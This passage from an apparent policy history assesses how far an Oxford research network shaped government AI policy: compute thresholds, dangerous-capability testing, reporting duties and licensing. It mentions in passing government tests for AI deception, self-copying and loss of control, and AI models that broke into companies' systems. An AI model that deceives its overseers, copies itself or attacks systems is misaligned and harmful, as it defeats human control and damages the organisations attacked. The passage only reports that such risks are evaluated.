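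The phrase is also evidence about where the order's 10^26 threshold came from, because a drafter who copied the phrase from the paper might have seen the figure there too. But Matheny had already proposed a similar threshold. The order also set a separate threshold for biological models, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow biological systems to other rules. Its drafters therefore needed another source, or their own judgement, for at least part of the scheme.

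The paper probably had some influence on the threshold, but confidence in this is low. Without the paper, the threshold would most likely have been the same or nearly the same.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Oxford has a stronger claim to have influenced what governments test for. Shevlane and colleagues, several of them from the Oxford group, proposed tests like those that Britain's institute took up a few months later. But others had already run some tests of this kind on GPT-4.

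Governments would probably have tested for some of these dangers anyway. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Collins said that worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons fitted existing national security priorities. Officials had worried about both for years, often without having heard the arguments that motivated people in the effective altruism movement. Collins was speaking to an audience close to that movement, and as a co-author of the July paper he had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

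The Trump administration's change of course supports the same conclusion. It revoked Biden's order, yet in 2026 it asked companies to submit new models for voluntary review. According to Crowell & Moring, Biden's order had required companies to share test results but did not encourage them to give the government the models themselves before sale. An administration hostile to the network therefore asked for more access than Biden had, after companies had built models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. But it used testing methods and staff that government had built up since 2023, so its decision does not show what would have happened without that earlier work.

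The Oxford network's influence is easier to see in tests for deception, self-copying and loss of control. Security agencies had less reason to think of these tests on their own, and FHI's researchers had been writing about machines with dangerous goals since before 2014. But researchers in California had similar worries, and the Alignment Research Center had run some of the first such tests.

We have moderate confidence that Oxford deserves substantial credit, shared with others, for what governments test AI models for. Without the group, governments would probably still have tested models, but they would probably have started later, with tests for weapons and cyberattack risks.

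### Duties to report to government

The British white paper cited evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Whittlestone worked, when it raised the possibility of compulsory reporting. The citation shows that evidence from the edge of the Oxford network reached a ministry, but Britain did not make reporting compulsory.

In the United States, the link to Oxford is through RAND, since the order relied on the same law that Matheny had suggested using six months earlier. Matheny had worked at FHI, but he had spent much longer in American intelligence and national security, where the idea of using such a law would have come more naturally. The July paper, published between his proposal and the order, supported reporting in general terms, so it may have made the idea more respectable.

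We are fairly confident that RAND deserves most of the credit for the American reporting duty, and moderately confident that the Oxford network helped prepare the ground for it. The duty would probably have been adopted without the July paper, because Matheny had already proposed both the duty and the legal power behind it.

### Licensing

Matheny, Alstott and Altman had all proposed licences before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July. The paper therefore cannot have started the public debate, and its authors did not suggest that it had.

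Leung and O'Keefe worked on policy at OpenAI and might have privately helped shape Altman's proposal, but no public document shows that they did. Even if they did, the idea might have come from their work at the company rather than from anything they learned at Oxford.

Oxford did not originate the licensing proposal, and this is the firmest of the five verdicts. The July paper's contribution was to explain when licences might be justified and how they could cover development as well as release. That has had little effect on the law, since by early December 2026 none of the governments that took up the 2023 agenda required frontier developers to obtain a licence. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require one for releases, but he introduced it only after AI models had broken into real companies' systems, which gave him a more immediate reason than the July paper did.
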